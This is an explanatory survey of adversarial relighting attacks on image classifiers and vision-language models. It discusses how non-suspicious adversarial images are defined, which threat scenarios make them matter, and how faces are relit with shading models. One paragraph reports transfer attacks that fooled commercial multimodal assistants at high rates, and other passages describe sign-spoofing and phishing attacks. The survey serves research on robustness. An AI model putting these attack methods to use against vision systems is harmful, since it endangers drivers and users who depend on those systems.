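# Adversarial relighting and non-suspicious adversarial images

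## What makes an adversarial image non-suspicious

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model err. In computer vision, the input is usually an image, such as a photograph of a dog that a classifier labels "frying pan". The attacker normally starts with an unaltered photograph, called the clean image, and changes it until the model under attack, called the victim model, gives a wrong answer. One way to do this is adversarial relighting, in which the attacker re-renders the photograph as if the scene were lit differently, for example with a lamp further to the left or a lower, warmer sun, and searches for lighting that makes the victim model err.

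Interest in adversarial images goes back to a finding by Szegedy and colleagues, which Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) recount in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. A very small change to the pixels of a correctly classified image could make a leading classifier switch labels, although a person would typically see no difference. Most later attacks also made changes of that kind. A relit photograph, however, may look quite unlike the clean image. The attacker only needs a person who sees the relit picture on its own to take it for an ordinary photograph, and a picture that meets this weaker condition is called non-suspicious. Researchers have defined the term in several conflicting ways.

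### Classifiers, losses and gradients

A digital image is a grid of numbers. In the common 8-bit format, each pixel holds three whole numbers between 0 and 255, for red, green and blue. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, a usual size for research classifiers, therefore has 150,528 numbers. A classifier is a function f that takes these numbers and returns a score for every label on a list. The label with the highest score is the prediction.

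The loss L(f(x), y) measures how wrong the classifier's prediction f(x) is for an image x with correct label y. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to the correct label, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of about 2.3. The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one for each adjustable number, showing how fast and in which direction the loss would change if that number increased slightly. Training uses the slopes for the model's internal parameters to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the slopes for the pixels to raise it.

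The simplest attack of this sort is the fast gradient sign method, which *Just Noticeable Difference for Machine Perception and Generation of Regularized Adversarial Images* (2021) describes as a one-step update that uses the sign of the gradient. It moves every number in the image up or down by the same small amount, in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, after each one, brings any number outside a permitted range back into it. Both are white-box attacks because computing the gradient requires access to the model's internals. A black-box attacker without that access must either send images to the victim model and observe its outputs, or optimise against a different model and hope the resulting image also fools the victim.

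An attacker can apply the gradient step to more than pixels. If a program renders the image from a description of the lighting, the attacker can compute the gradient for the light's colour and adjust the colour. *Light as Deception* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this in a relighting attack called LightD.

Many relighting attacks target models that have no fixed list of labels. CLIP, a widely used vision-language model (a model that relates images to text), has an image encoder and a text encoder. Each encoder turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that marks a position in a shared space. Training brings the embeddings of matching images and captions close together. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. To label a photograph, a user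 writes the candidate labels as text, embeds them, and picks the one with the highest cosine similarity to the embedded image.

In *When Lighting Deceives*, Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025) use this procedure to define the attack's objective. They compute the similarity between the image and each label, then convert the similarities into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises *e* to each value and divides each result by the sum of the results. The loss, which the attack tries to increase, is the negative logarithm of the correct label's probability.

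Small changes in similarity can change the label CLIP assigns. In an invented example, a photograph of a cat has cosine similarities of 0.28 to "cat", 0.24 to "dog" and 0.20 to "fox". The released CLIP models multiply similarities by a learned factor of about 100 before the softmax, which gives "cat" a probability of 98%. (Liu and colleagues' printed formula omits this factor, which does not affect the order of the labels.) If a change of light lowers the similarity to "cat" to 0.23 and raises the similarity to "dog" to 0.25, the probability of "cat" falls to 12%, the loss rises from 0.02 to 2.1, and the model labels the picture "dog".

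### What a norm measures, and what light does to it

Without some restriction the attacker could replace the cat with a real dog and call the result a success. The standard restriction is a numerical limit on the change, and an attack that respects it is a norm-bounded attack:

maximise L(f(x + δ), y) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε

Here x is the clean image, y is its correct label, and δ is the list of changes to the image's pixel values. The norm ‖δ‖ₚ measures the size of δ, and ε is the limit on that size. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) gives the two common choices of p. The norm is the Euclidean distance between the two images when p = 2, and the largest change to any single value when p = ∞. With p = ∞, a limit of 4/255 lets each red, green or blue value move by at most four of its 255 steps.

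Attacks of this type still succeed against recent systems. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) optimised norm-bounded changes against stand-in models and transferred them to commercial ones. Their attack succeeded 60% of the time on GPT-6 Astra, up from 40% with an earlier method, and 97% of the time on Claude Sonnet 5.5, up from 85%. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes the problem's persistence to a mismatch between machine and human perception, in which the space of images that a network treats as one concept has far more dimensions than the space that humans treat as that concept.

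The norm is meant to approximate what people can see. *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) gives the usual reasoning, that because the changes are very small, they are "mostly imperceptible" to people and carry no meaning. But the norm is a poor approximation for changes in lighting. Brightening a grey pixel from 100 to 150 changes it by 50 steps, more than twelve times the four steps that a limit of 4/255 allows. In the standard encoding for screens, this is roughly 2.4 times as much light, or a little more than one stop on a camera. A cloud moving off the sun can cause the same change, and nobody would find the brighter photograph odd. The Euclidean norm has the same problem. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, brightening a whole 224-by-224 picture by 50 steps moves it a distance of about 76, while the largest change within 4/255 moves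 it about 6.

The same problem arises with changes other than lighting. Gilmer and colleagues point out that shifting a picture sideways by one pixel looks subtle to a person but, for most images, is a large change in any norm of this family. They also reproduce a demonstration by Wang and Bovik in which several altered pictures are all the same Euclidean distance from a reference image, though some look close to it and others look dramatically different. Raising ε therefore does not help, because a limit loose enough to allow sunset lighting also allows heavy static.

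A perturbation with a small norm can even change what a picture shows. Standard benchmark attacks on CIFAR10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, made 10% of the adversarial test images invalid, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024). People found some of these images ambiguous. In others, the perturbation had added features of birds, deer or dogs, so the classifier's "error" matched the answer a person would have given. At such low resolution, changing each pixel by a few intensity steps can be enough to make one animal look like another.

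Unrestricted attacks drop the numerical limit but must preserve the picture's meaning. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any image. An image counted if every human judge agreed that it plainly showed a bird, or plainly showed a bicycle, while the model confidently gave the other answer. This rule is clear and a panel can apply it, but it doesn't require the image to look unaltered. A photograph of a bicycle with purple stripes painted across it could qualify as long as the judges still saw a bicycle.

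### Five sets of rules for the attacker

Gilmer and colleagues had described five "action spaces" a few months earlier, each defining what an attacker may submit. Two start from an image that the attacker did not choose, and the other three let the attacker supply anything that meets a condition. The examples in the table illustrate an attack on a dog classifier.

| Action space | Starting image | What the result must satisfy | Example that qualifies |
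|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Given to the attacker | A person cannot detect any change | A given dog photograph with invisible noise |
| Content-preserving perturbation | Given to the attacker | The same content is still plainly there | The same photograph with a thick line drawn across it |
| Non-suspicious input | The attacker's choice | A person takes it for a real input | Any believable photograph, found, staged or synthetic |
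| Content-constrained input | The attacker's choice | It contains a required kind of content | A cartoon of any dog |
| Unconstrained input | The attacker's choice | Nothing | Coloured static |

Gilmer and colleagues chose the word "indistinguishable" deliberately, because it implies a comparison with the starting image. An input can be non-suspicious in their sense without any such comparison, and often there is no starting image, since the attacker may have made the input from scratch.

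Relighting a given photograph combines the constraints in the content-preserving and non-suspicious rows. The attacker starts with a particular picture and must preserve what it shows, because a wrong label from the classifier proves little if the new light hides a dog in shadow or makes it look like a wolf. This content-preserving rule still allows glaring alterations. Gilmer and colleagues demonstrated this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, using the strongest defence then available for it. Changing only background pixels, which left the digit legible, reduced the defended model's accuracy to zero, and drawing a random line across the digit typically fooled the model within about six tries. No one could mistake those pictures for untouched scans. A relighting attacker also wants the picture to pass as a photograph, which is the non-suspicious rule. That rule alone would let the attacker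 discard the original and submit a different convincing picture.

Adversarial relighting, as researchers practise it, follows both rules by keeping the scene the same and the light believable. An image can follow one rule and break the other. A portrait with a green halo along the jaw still shows the same person but looks doctored. A street scene so dark that the stop sign has vanished looks like an ordinary night photograph but no longer contains what the classifier was supposed to find. An evaluation therefore has to check both, because a score for one is weak evidence about the other.

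### Definitions of non-suspiciousness

Gilmer and colleagues described the non-suspicious rule in a sentence and left open how to measure it. Two years later, Tong, Guo and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Towards Robustness against Unsuspicious Adversarial Examples* that what makes an adversarial example suspicious had remained "largely informal and subjective". They observed that a change nobody can perceive is certainly unsuspicious, but that imperceptibility is far from necessary, because attacks on physical objects leave plainly visible marks that passers-by ignore.

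Their own proposal is based on attention and divides an image into a foreground that draws the eye and a background that does not. In one illustration, they allow changes of up to 4/255 in the foreground and 20/255 in the background. The optimisation also penalises changes likely to draw a viewer's gaze to the background, as estimated by DeepGaze II, a program that predicts where people will look. This definition is convenient because a computer can evaluate it without human participants, but it is of little use for relighting. Light also falls on the foreground, and evening sun on a face would exceed the 4/255 limit, however natural it looked.

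Yang and colleagues built LightD as an explicitly non-suspicious attack and gave the idea a formula. They let Ω stand for the human visual system, I for the clean image and I′ for the altered one, and have the attacker choose the I′ that scores highest on the attack objective subject to

Ω(I′) = Ω(I)

It is hard to say what would satisfy this condition, even though it is written as an exact equality. If Ω is everything a person sees, the two pictures must look the same, and any visible change of light violates the condition. If Ω is only the content that a person recognises, the condition requires only that this content be preserved. The surrounding text supports this second reading, since it allows any transformation that preserves the "visual semantic content", and the striped bicycle would pass. Yang and colleagues do not provide a procedure for evaluating Ω under either reading. Their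 optimisation uses the cosine similarity between CLIP embeddings of the relit and clean images, and they assess the results with NIQE, a software score of image quality. Both quantities can be computed, and either may be a sensible guide, but neither is Ω. The formula therefore describes a desired output, but no experiment could show that a given picture fails the condition.

Research on text had already produced a definition that an experiment can test. Indistinguishable changes have no clear counterpart in text, because two different sentences always differ visibly. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore treats non-suspicion as a separate constraint, alongside meaning, grammar and the number of changed characters. Judges read a shuffled mix of real and altered texts and mark each as real or computer-altered. An altered text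 is non-suspicious if the share of judges who mark it as altered is at most a chosen threshold between 0 and 1.

When Morris and colleagues ran such a study on film-review sentences altered by an existing attack, the judges sorted real from altered with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. After the researchers tightened the rules on which words the attack could swap, accuracy fell to 58.8%. People could therefore detect the alterations, and stricter rules made them harder to detect. But these figures are averages over all the sentences, so they don't show how many individual sentences stayed under any particular cap.

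Morris and colleagues stress that their definition depends on context, and this applies to images too. A sentence that seems normal in a small child's homework may look odd in an academic paper. Similarly, magenta light on a face is unremarkable among concert photographs but strange in a passport archive, so "non-suspicious" is incomplete until someone specifies where the viewer thinks the image comes from. The definition also has a weakness that carries over to images, which is that people flag genuine items as well. If judges flag a quarter of real photographs, ordinary pictures would fail a 10% cap, and the definition gives no reference point for setting the cap.

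Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) supply the reference point in *SCOOTER*, a framework for studying how people see unrestricted adversarial images. Their Definition 1 assumes a clean image x with exactly one correct label, which the victim model gets right, and a transformation that no pixel norm defines. The altered image x′ is an unrestricted adversarial example if it meets three conditions:

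1. People most often give x′ the same label as x.
2. The victim model gives x′ a different label from the one people give it.
3. The mean human rating of perceived modification for altered images lies within a tolerance Δ of the mean for real ones: |E[R(x′)] − E[R(x)]| ≤ Δ.

The first condition, content preservation, is milder than the unanimity Brown and colleagues require, since the most frequent label is enough. The third condition is that the image be non-suspicious. Raters see one picture at a time and score it on a five-point scale from −2, "Definitely Modified", to +2, "Definitely Real". Fazlija and colleagues set Δ, the allowed difference between the average scores of altered and clean images, at 0.2. In one of their experiments unmodified photographs averaged 0.92, well below the maximum, so the altered ones would have had to average between 0.72 and 1.12. The test compares altered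 images with the collection the clean images came from, rather than with an ideal of photographic realism. If that collection consists of old, badly lit, low-resolution pictures, an altered picture with the same defects meets the standard.

Fazlija and colleagues use an equivalence test for the third condition, because a standard test that finds no difference may have had too few participants to detect one. The equivalence test starts from the assumption that the two means differ by more than 0.2, and the means count as equivalent only if the data rule out a gap of that size in both directions. An attack whose images looked markedly *more* genuine than real photographs would therefore fail too. This is odd as an account of suspicion, but it follows from the aim of matching the source collection.

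A more serious limitation is that the third condition concerns averages. Its expectation is taken over the whole distribution of clean images, so the definition describes an attack, although it reads as if it classified single images. Suppose that of 100 altered images, 94 earn exactly the ratings of real photographs, 0.92 on average, and six are so crude that every rater gives them −2. The mean drops by about 0.18, which is within the tolerance. Those six failures matter to an attacker who needs one particular relit photograph to get past one particular person, and Morris and colleagues' cap on each item is better suited to that case. A researcher could also combine the two approaches by rating each altered picture separately and basing the cap on how often the same judges flag genuine ones.

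### Two questions for the viewer

These disagreements involve two questions that a viewer might face. The first is whether a picture differs from the original, which the viewer can judge only by seeing both. The second is whether a picture looks real, which takes only that picture and some experience of photographs. Pictures of the same kitchen in morning light and by lamplight are visibly different, yet both look real. An altered image that no one can tell from a genuine-looking original must also look genuine, but a visible difference need not make an image look false, and a closer match to the original need not make it look more real.

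*Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) compares attacks using one software score for similarity to the clean image and several for the quality of the altered image, judged without a reference. AdvFlow had the highest similarity, 0.98 out of 1, but one of the lower scores on the quality measure NIMA, 4.74. ACA, which rebuilds the image with a generative model, had the lowest similarity, around 0.52, but the highest NIMA score, 5.38. Ranking these two attacks by "naturalness" would therefore give opposite results depending on which score was used, and neither score is a substitute for the judgment of human viewers.

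Much of the literature does not keep the questions apart, usually because it uses the word "imperceptible" loosely. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, a theoretical paper from 2026, defines an adversarial example as a "naturally-looking" input and a few sentences later explains that the altered and original pictures seem identical to the eye. This is harmless for tiny perturbations, because a picture that seems identical to a natural one also looks natural. Relighting visibly changes the picture, so whether the result looks natural needs separate evidence. *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization*, which deals with medical scans, uses the word in another sense. It calls a perturbation imperceptible if a human observer would still classify and locate things in the image as before, which amounts to content preservation.

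Fazlija and colleagues use "imperceptibility" to mean that a picture looks real, whereas the older sense is that people don't notice changes from the original. Their raters judge one picture at a time from a random mix and need not see both versions of a scene. When an attack fails this test, people have doubted its pictures without comparing them with the originals. A reader who takes the term in its older sense could wrongly conclude that people noticed changes from the originals.

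Confusing naturalness with similarity to the original affects the design of relighting attacks. Yang and colleagues justify dropping the norm limit by noting that a viewer has no original to compare against, yet their objective measures "visual naturalness" by similarity to that original. Liu and colleagues likewise measure "perceptual naturalness" with LPIPS, the distance between the relit and clean images in a neural network's internal features. Such terms discourage blown-out highlights and melted objects, but they also penalise the relighting itself. A convincing dusk scores worse than a faint, implausible glow, so attacks tuned this way tend to make weak lighting changes even when stronger ones would look more realistic.

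Song and colleagues' attack, which edits background, weather, lighting and materials through written instructions, uses a single check for both content preservation and suspicion. A multimodal language model receives the source and edited images side by side, with a description of the source and the requested edit, and assesses whether the result is plausible, whether the main subject has survived and whether anything else has changed. This suits content preservation well, but it is less suited to testing suspicion because the eventual viewer will not have the original image or the edit request. Someone who knows that fog was requested may accept fog that would puzzle a stranger, and someone who can see the original may reject the edited image over a missing lamp post that a stranger would not notice.

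Even when the question is the same, whether an image seems suspicious depends on who is looking. Gilmer and colleagues note that people's ability to tell an altered image from its original varies with how long they have to decide and how motivated they are to find a difference. The same must hold for judging a single picture. Raters who know that half the images are fakes look harder than someone scrolling past, so a relit photograph that they accept as real has passed a stricter test than most viewers would apply, and one that they flag might still go unnoticed in use.

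## When a plausible appearance matters to an attacker

An attacker has a reason to make an image believable in some settings but not in others. People look at photographs on a social network, but in ordinary driving nobody looks at the many pictures a car's camera takes every second. Whether a plausible appearance matters depends on who sees the input, whether they see it before or after the system acts on it, how long they have, and whether they are looking for tampering. Gilmer and colleagues asked similar questions about a dozen or so possible attacks, which they presented as sketches rather than full security analyses.

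### Guards, listeners and viewers

In one scenario, a site has banned a group of people, and the group wants to get any one of its members inside. Cameras compare every face with a list of banned faces. Guards at the entrances make sure that everyone's face is visible and look out for odd behaviour. A disguise therefore has to defeat the matching software and still look like a real, mostly uncovered face. Without guards, it would only have to fool the software. The disguise does not have to resemble the wearer, because the guards do not know what the banned people look like.

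An attacker needs a more plausible appearance at a checkpoint that admits only people on an approved list, because a guard may compare the visitor with the stored picture that the software has matched. Gilmer and colleagues expect an attacker there to prefer a good prosthetic mask, which fools both the guard and the software, to patterned glasses that fool only the software.

Voice assistants raise the same issue. The attacker hides a command, such as an order to unlock a security system, in a voicemail or a television advertisement. Making the command sound innocent helps only if someone in the room would otherwise step in and the assistant doesn't announce what it is doing. An attacker who doesn't mind the announcement would have little reason to mind a strange noise before it. Other researchers have built hidden commands that sound like unintelligible noise and others that are 99% similar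 to a clean recording. Gilmer and colleagues say the device's location affects how much less suspicious a listener would find the near-copy than a brief burst of noise.

Some audiences willingly cooperate with the attacker. People who watch a pirated boxing match want to see the boxing, so they put up with odd cropping, a thick border or a re-filmed television screen, all of which pirates already use to get past copyright-matching software. The pirate has to preserve the content but doesn't have to hide the edits. Much the same applies to someone who posts compromising pictures of another person to harass them. The viewers are bystanders, and the harm depends on their recognising the victim, whether or not they can tell the image was edited.

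It also matters whether a person checks the image after the software has read it. Suppose a driver alters a licence plate so that a traffic camera's software misreads it but a person still reads it correctly. Staff may review the photographs, and anyone who wrongly receives a ticket can contest it, so the main effect of the misreading is to ensure that a person looks at the photograph. Gilmer and colleagues think that a driver would do better with fake mud, or with a clear spray intended to overexpose the plate in photographs, because these stop the reviewer from reading the plate too. Adversarial relighting leaves the content legible by design, so anyone who checks the software's answer against the relit image has what they need to correct the error.

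### Whether any attacker needs an invisible change

Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product, service or system whose attackers had to keep an altered input indistinguishable from the original, but found no compelling example. They conceded that subtle changes can give an attacker better deniability and let an attack run longer before anyone discovers it. But an attacker who cannot make an invisible change may still succeed with a visible one or by starting from a different image.

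Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) replied directly in *AdVersarial*, a study of ad-blockers that recognise advertisements by their appearance. An advertising network wants to get particular advertisements past the blocker and cannot keep trying new ones until one evades detection. It can study the blocker's code, which runs on users' machines, and it wants readers not to notice the changes. Tramèr and colleagues call this a perfect example of the threat that norm-bounded attacks represent. Their altered advertisements, disclosure logos and page content misled seven visual ad detectors with 100% success.

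The attacker in this example must start from a given image and cares how the result looks. The example doesn't show that the result must be indistinguishable from the original, because the reader has never seen the unaltered advertisement and would accept warmer light on a bottle of lemonade just as readily as an invisible change. The strongest demand for an invisible change may come from the advertiser, the network's own customer, which has the original artwork and might object to a shift in its brand's colours.

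The argument supports dropping the norm limit for relighting, and the two benefits of subtlety still apply because bad light is a common and innocent reason for a bad picture. But believable lighting is itself a restriction. An attacker who accepts it searches a smaller set of images than one who will use any image, and so can at best do equally well against the model. If nobody looks at the image, the restriction has no benefit to offset the loss of strength.

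An attacker who can choose the image has an even easier option. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker alters nothing and relies on the model's ordinary mistakes. A genuine photograph in difficult light that the model already gets wrong would show no signs of tampering. Optimised relighting becomes worth the effort when the attacker needs the model to get a particular picture wrong and it does not already do so.

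### The stop sign and easier ways to stop a car

Papers on adversarial images often motivate their work with a stop sign altered slightly so that self-driving cars miss it. Gilmer and colleagues object that the attacker could instead put a bag over the sign, cover it with a picture of another sign, or knock it over. Knocking it over takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light, from any angle, and against every model. Wind also blows signs down, so the designers of self-driving cars have to cope with missing signs anyway. Gilmer and colleagues warn more generally that if an attacker can reach the goal more easily without making a model mislabel anything, research on mislabelling may not address what matters for that system's security.

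Recent events in Denver fit the warning. Tangermann (2026) reports in *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* that a man there stops Waymo's driverless taxis by pulling his car in front of them, sets traffic cones around them and throws eggs. He does this in plain view. The cars identify the cones correctly and stay put because they are programmed to treat cones as marking a no-go zone. Police attribute about 30 eggings since September to him, Stumpf reports in *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months*.

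Even attackers who want a model to err can use an obvious attack. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes a method that attacks models with printed words. It succeeded 95.5% of the time against CloudTrack, an object-tracking system for drones. In one case, a drone looking for a police car followed a civilian vehicle with a sign reading "POLICE SANTA CRUZ".

The objection that an attacker could simply knock down a stop sign is weaker when the attacker wants human drivers to notice nothing. A fallen sign affects everyone on the road, and somebody will report it. A change that misleads only the software could stay in place for weeks, and Gilmer and colleagues allow for this longer use. How useful this is to an attacker depends on whether such changes work on the cars people actually drive.

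### Tests on commercial vehicles

A team at the University of California, Irvine, tested attacks on cars already on the market in a study for the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. UC Irvine (2025) calls it the first large-scale evaluation of traffic-sign recognition in top-selling consumer brands. The researchers took the three most representative attack designs from academic work and made them into stickers with swirling, multicoloured patterns, which anyone with a graphics card and a colour printer could produce. Some attacks aimed to hide a real sign, and others to make the car register a sign that was not there. The attacks succeeded 100% of the time against certain functions of certain commercial systems, but that success did not generalise to other systems and functions.

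Part of the explanation is what the researchers call spatial memorisation, a feature of many commercial systems that keeps a sign in memory once it has been detected. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to keep working throughout the car's approach, while a fake sign may need to be detected only briefly. Suppose a car examines 20 independent frames on its way to a sign, and a single detection is enough. An attack that hides the sign in 90% of frames would keep it hidden in all 20 only 12% of the time, while a fake sign recognised in 10% of frames would be detected at least once 88% of the time. Real frames are not independent, and a system may require several detections, but the asymmetry remains. Ningfei Wang, the study's lead author, said that the feature made faking a stop sign "much easier than we expected".

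This kind of memory makes relighting attacks on signs harder. Relighting a real sign can at most make the car miss or misread it, and the effect would have to last while the distance, the angle and perhaps the daylight changed. A high success rate on single photographs is weak evidence that the effect would last.

Fake signs have since worked better on the road. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), two of them from the Irvine team, used an image generator to make pictures that look like logos or street art but that recognition systems classify as traffic signs. They drove two production vehicles from leading brands past the pictures on a sunny afternoon, ten times for each set-up, with the picture either straight ahead or off to the side. An experimenter watched the displays for a 5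 km/h speed limit or a children-crossing sign, and the team cleared the car's memory between runs. The false sign appeared on the display in 97% of runs. This was a black-box attack, because the team had optimised the images against a different model from the ones in the cars. The test was small, however, and covered only two vehicles in good weather.

Displaying a sign on the dashboard is also a milder outcome than making the car brake. Ma and colleagues studied braking only in simulation, where their fake stop sign halted the car in all ten trials and earlier attacks halted it in none. Their sign did better mainly because it could be detected from farther away, which gives the car more time to react. In an outdoor comparison, a detector recognised their picture from as far as 30 metres, compared with about 15 metres for an older design.

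Ma and colleagues give three reasons for wanting the pictures to look ordinary. Street art doesn't break traffic regulations as defacing a sign does, drivers and officials are less likely to react to it, and the attacker can put it on a T-shirt or the back of a van. They asked 121 people whether each image contained a real sign and whether it was likely to appear in daily life. For their own images, 21% saw a real sign and 41% thought the image likely in daily life. The daily-life figure was 12% to 18% for three earlier attacks and 63% for a fourth design, but that design included the word "STOP", and 68% of people took it for a real stop sign.

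Most participants did not find the pictures ordinary, but the cars still registered them, so plausibility played no part in fooling the recogniser. A plausible picture helps the attacker by staying up longer before somebody removes it, and a survey of opinions about images does not measure that.

### Driving, surveillance and household robots

Liu and colleagues motivate their relighting attack by citing the use of vision-language models in autonomous driving and security surveillance. The same two settings appear in Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks*, where the attacker shines a coloured triangle of light into the scene. They keep the triangle small and half transparent to balance effectiveness against "visual stealthiness". Stealthiness could matter in surveillance, since a guard at a monitor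 might wonder about a coloured triangle on a wall. Nobody watches the camera feed in a driverless car, so the triangle only has to avoid suspicion from people in the street.

A digitally relit image is even harder to use against a car, because the attacker has to get it into the camera feed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, assume an attacker who has this access and adds noise to the frames. This attacker could also relight the frames, but would have no viewer to deceive. The driver may see the model's text, however, so plausible text matters more to this attacker than plausible images. Zhang and colleagues note that their attack reduces the quality of the text less than a standard attack does, and that better language could make the attack harder for drivers to detect.

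Robots in the home share their surroundings with people, who could notice an attack. *Shedding Light on VLN Robustness* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) attacks simulated robots that follow spoken-style instructions through a house, changing only the brightness of a single light that covers the whole scene. One version of the attack searches for a steady brightness that sends the robot astray. Another switches the light on or off whenever a one-step prediction shows that doing so would turn the robot further from its goal. A resident would not find the steady light suspicious, but would see the switched light going on and off as the robot moved. Judging single images would miss this, because each frame would show an ordinary room, lit or dark. The attacker also needs control of the lights and repeated trial runs that reveal the robot's position and heading, and someone with that much access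 to a home may have simpler ways to cause trouble.

Li and colleagues chose household lighting because robots meet changes of light every day, rather than for stealth. They argue that failures caused by bizarre textures have little practical relevance because robots will hardly ever meet such textures. Liu and colleagues likewise present their attack as a way to evaluate how well models cope with changes in illumination. On this view, believable images matter for testing because a model that fails under believable light could fail without an attacker. This is a better reason to study relighting for cars and robots than the possibility that an attacker will manipulate the light. However, a search for the worst lighting can show that a model fails but doesn't measure how often ordinary light would cause the failure.

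Li and colleagues offer weak evidence that ordinary changes in light affect navigation. They ran 200 navigation episodes while varying the brightness from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.1. The success rate rose and fell without any trend, and the best and worst levels differed by nearly ten percentage points. If light had no effect, and each of the 21 levels had 200 independent attempts and a success rate between 50% and 80%, chance alone would typically produce a gap of more than ten points. Using the same rooms and instructions at every level would shrink the gap expected by chance, so the effect may still be real.

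### Pictures and pages that people see online

Online attackers often have to deceive a person as well as software, most clearly in phishing. A fake login page must get past an automatic detector and then persuade someone to type in a password. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) tested both requirements in a study with 470 participants. Each participant judged 15 screenshots of webpages showing well-known brands, seven of which were legitimate. The other eight were ordinary phishing pages for half the participants, while the rest saw adversarial pages that had got past a detector.

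Yuan and colleagues made four kinds of alteration themselves, and three deceived people about as well as ordinary phishing pages did. People noticed the fourth, added typing errors, more often. They tended to overlook a new background image, although it changed far more of the page. Adversarial pages made by real criminals were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages, so a page altered to get past a detector can deceive fewer people. Because the participants knew the study was about phishing, the researchers treat the participants' performance as an upper bound on how well users would do in daily life.

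Yuan and colleagues tested web pages, not relit photographs, but their result supports the idea behind non-suspicious attacks, that people can miss a large visible change yet notice a tiny one. Relighting studies could also borrow their comparison of altered and unaltered phishing pages, which shows how much the alteration itself increases the risk that people will notice the attack.

Appearance matters less for other uploads. Gilmer and colleagues describe a troll who wants to get any objectionable picture onto a social network and will accept large, obvious changes to do it. Other users may report the picture, but they will do so because of what it shows, so natural lighting would not protect it.

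### People who alter their own photographs

A natural look may matter most when the "attacker" is protecting themselves. Face de-identification alters a face so that recognition software cannot tell whose it is. The attacker is the person in the photograph, or someone acting for them, and the recognition software is the victim model. *Face De-Identification* (Wei, Yu and Zhao, 2026), a survey of 112 methods, includes naturalness among its formal criteria. The altered image should remain photorealistic and free of visible artefacts, so that it is usable and socially acceptable.

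Wei and colleagues add that physical methods, such as patterned glasses, make-up and projected light, can defeat the software and still be unusable if they attract suspicion, unwanted attention or legal trouble. They list "adversarial illumination" as one class of physical method, in which a change to the surrounding light looks natural but disrupts recognition. Relighting a finished photograph in software would fall under their digital methods, which are easier to control but leave an identifiable original on someone's device.

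Definitions of the goal differ. Wei and colleagues require that neither software nor a human observer can recognise the person. The title of *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) describes a different goal, in which machines cannot extract the person's identity but people can still perceive it. Relighting suits this goal because people will normally recognise a friend's face by lamplight. It can meet the stricter definition only if the light hides so much of the face that the portrait loses its purpose.

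Someone who posts a portrait can also compare it with the original, and friends know the face from life. Both may reject a picture that a stranger would accept as an ordinary photograph, for instance because the shadows make the nose look wrong. The picture therefore needs to be a good likeness as well as have believable light, but the change can be visible, since people happily post pictures with filters.

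Success against the software also needs a narrower definition here. In many attacks, any error counts as a success, but Wei and colleagues require that the altered face match nobody else, because a false match could link the photograph to a stranger. A relighting method that only moves a face away from its owner's identity does not rule out a false match.

Another difficulty is that someone who posts a protected photograph always goes first. Gilmer and colleagues point out that a model's defender has a significant advantage if the attacker has to go first, because the defender can collect examples of the attack and train on them. The photograph may stay online for years, and whoever wants to identify the face can try each new recogniser on it, including ones trained on relit portraits.

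## Relighting with shading models and lightness curves

To hide a face from recognition software by changing the light, an attacker must compute the relit photograph. Two early methods use a known formula in which the attacker adjusts only a few numbers. Adversarial relighting against face recognition (ARA) describes the light on a face with nine numbers, and the Adversarial Lightness Attack (ALA) adjusts the brightness of any photograph with 64. Each number affects many pixels, so attackers cannot change every pixel independently, as they could in a norm-bounded attack.

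### Nine numbers for the light on a face

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Relighting Against Face Recognition*, built ARA on the Lambertian model, a standard simplification in computer graphics. The model treats a surface as perfectly matte, so a point on it looks equally bright from every viewing angle. Each pixel is then a product:

pixel = reflectance × shading

Reflectance is the share of incoming light that the skin sends back, which differs between a lip and a cheek. Shading is the amount of light that reaches the skin. It depends on the lighting and on the surface normal, the direction the skin faces at that point.

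A full description of the lighting would state how much light comes from each direction. Spherical harmonics give a shorter description. They are fixed patterns of light and dark over all directions, ordered from coarse to fine, and a weighted sum of them can reproduce any lighting, much as a sum of pure tones can reproduce a sound. The first pattern is uniform. The next three vary from dark to bright along the left-right, up-down and front-back axes, and five finer patterns follow. These nine are usually enough for a matte surface, because each point on it gathers light from the whole half of the surroundings it faces, which blurs fine detail in the lighting.

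The attacker can therefore describe the light with nine weights, called coefficients. If the normal has components x, y and z, the shading is, apart from fixed constants,

shading = c₁ + c₂x + c₃y + c₄z + c₅xy + c₆xz + c₇yz + c₈(x² − y²) + c₉(3z² − 1)

To relight the face, the attacker keeps the reflectance and replaces the shading:

new pixel = old pixel × (new shading / old shading)

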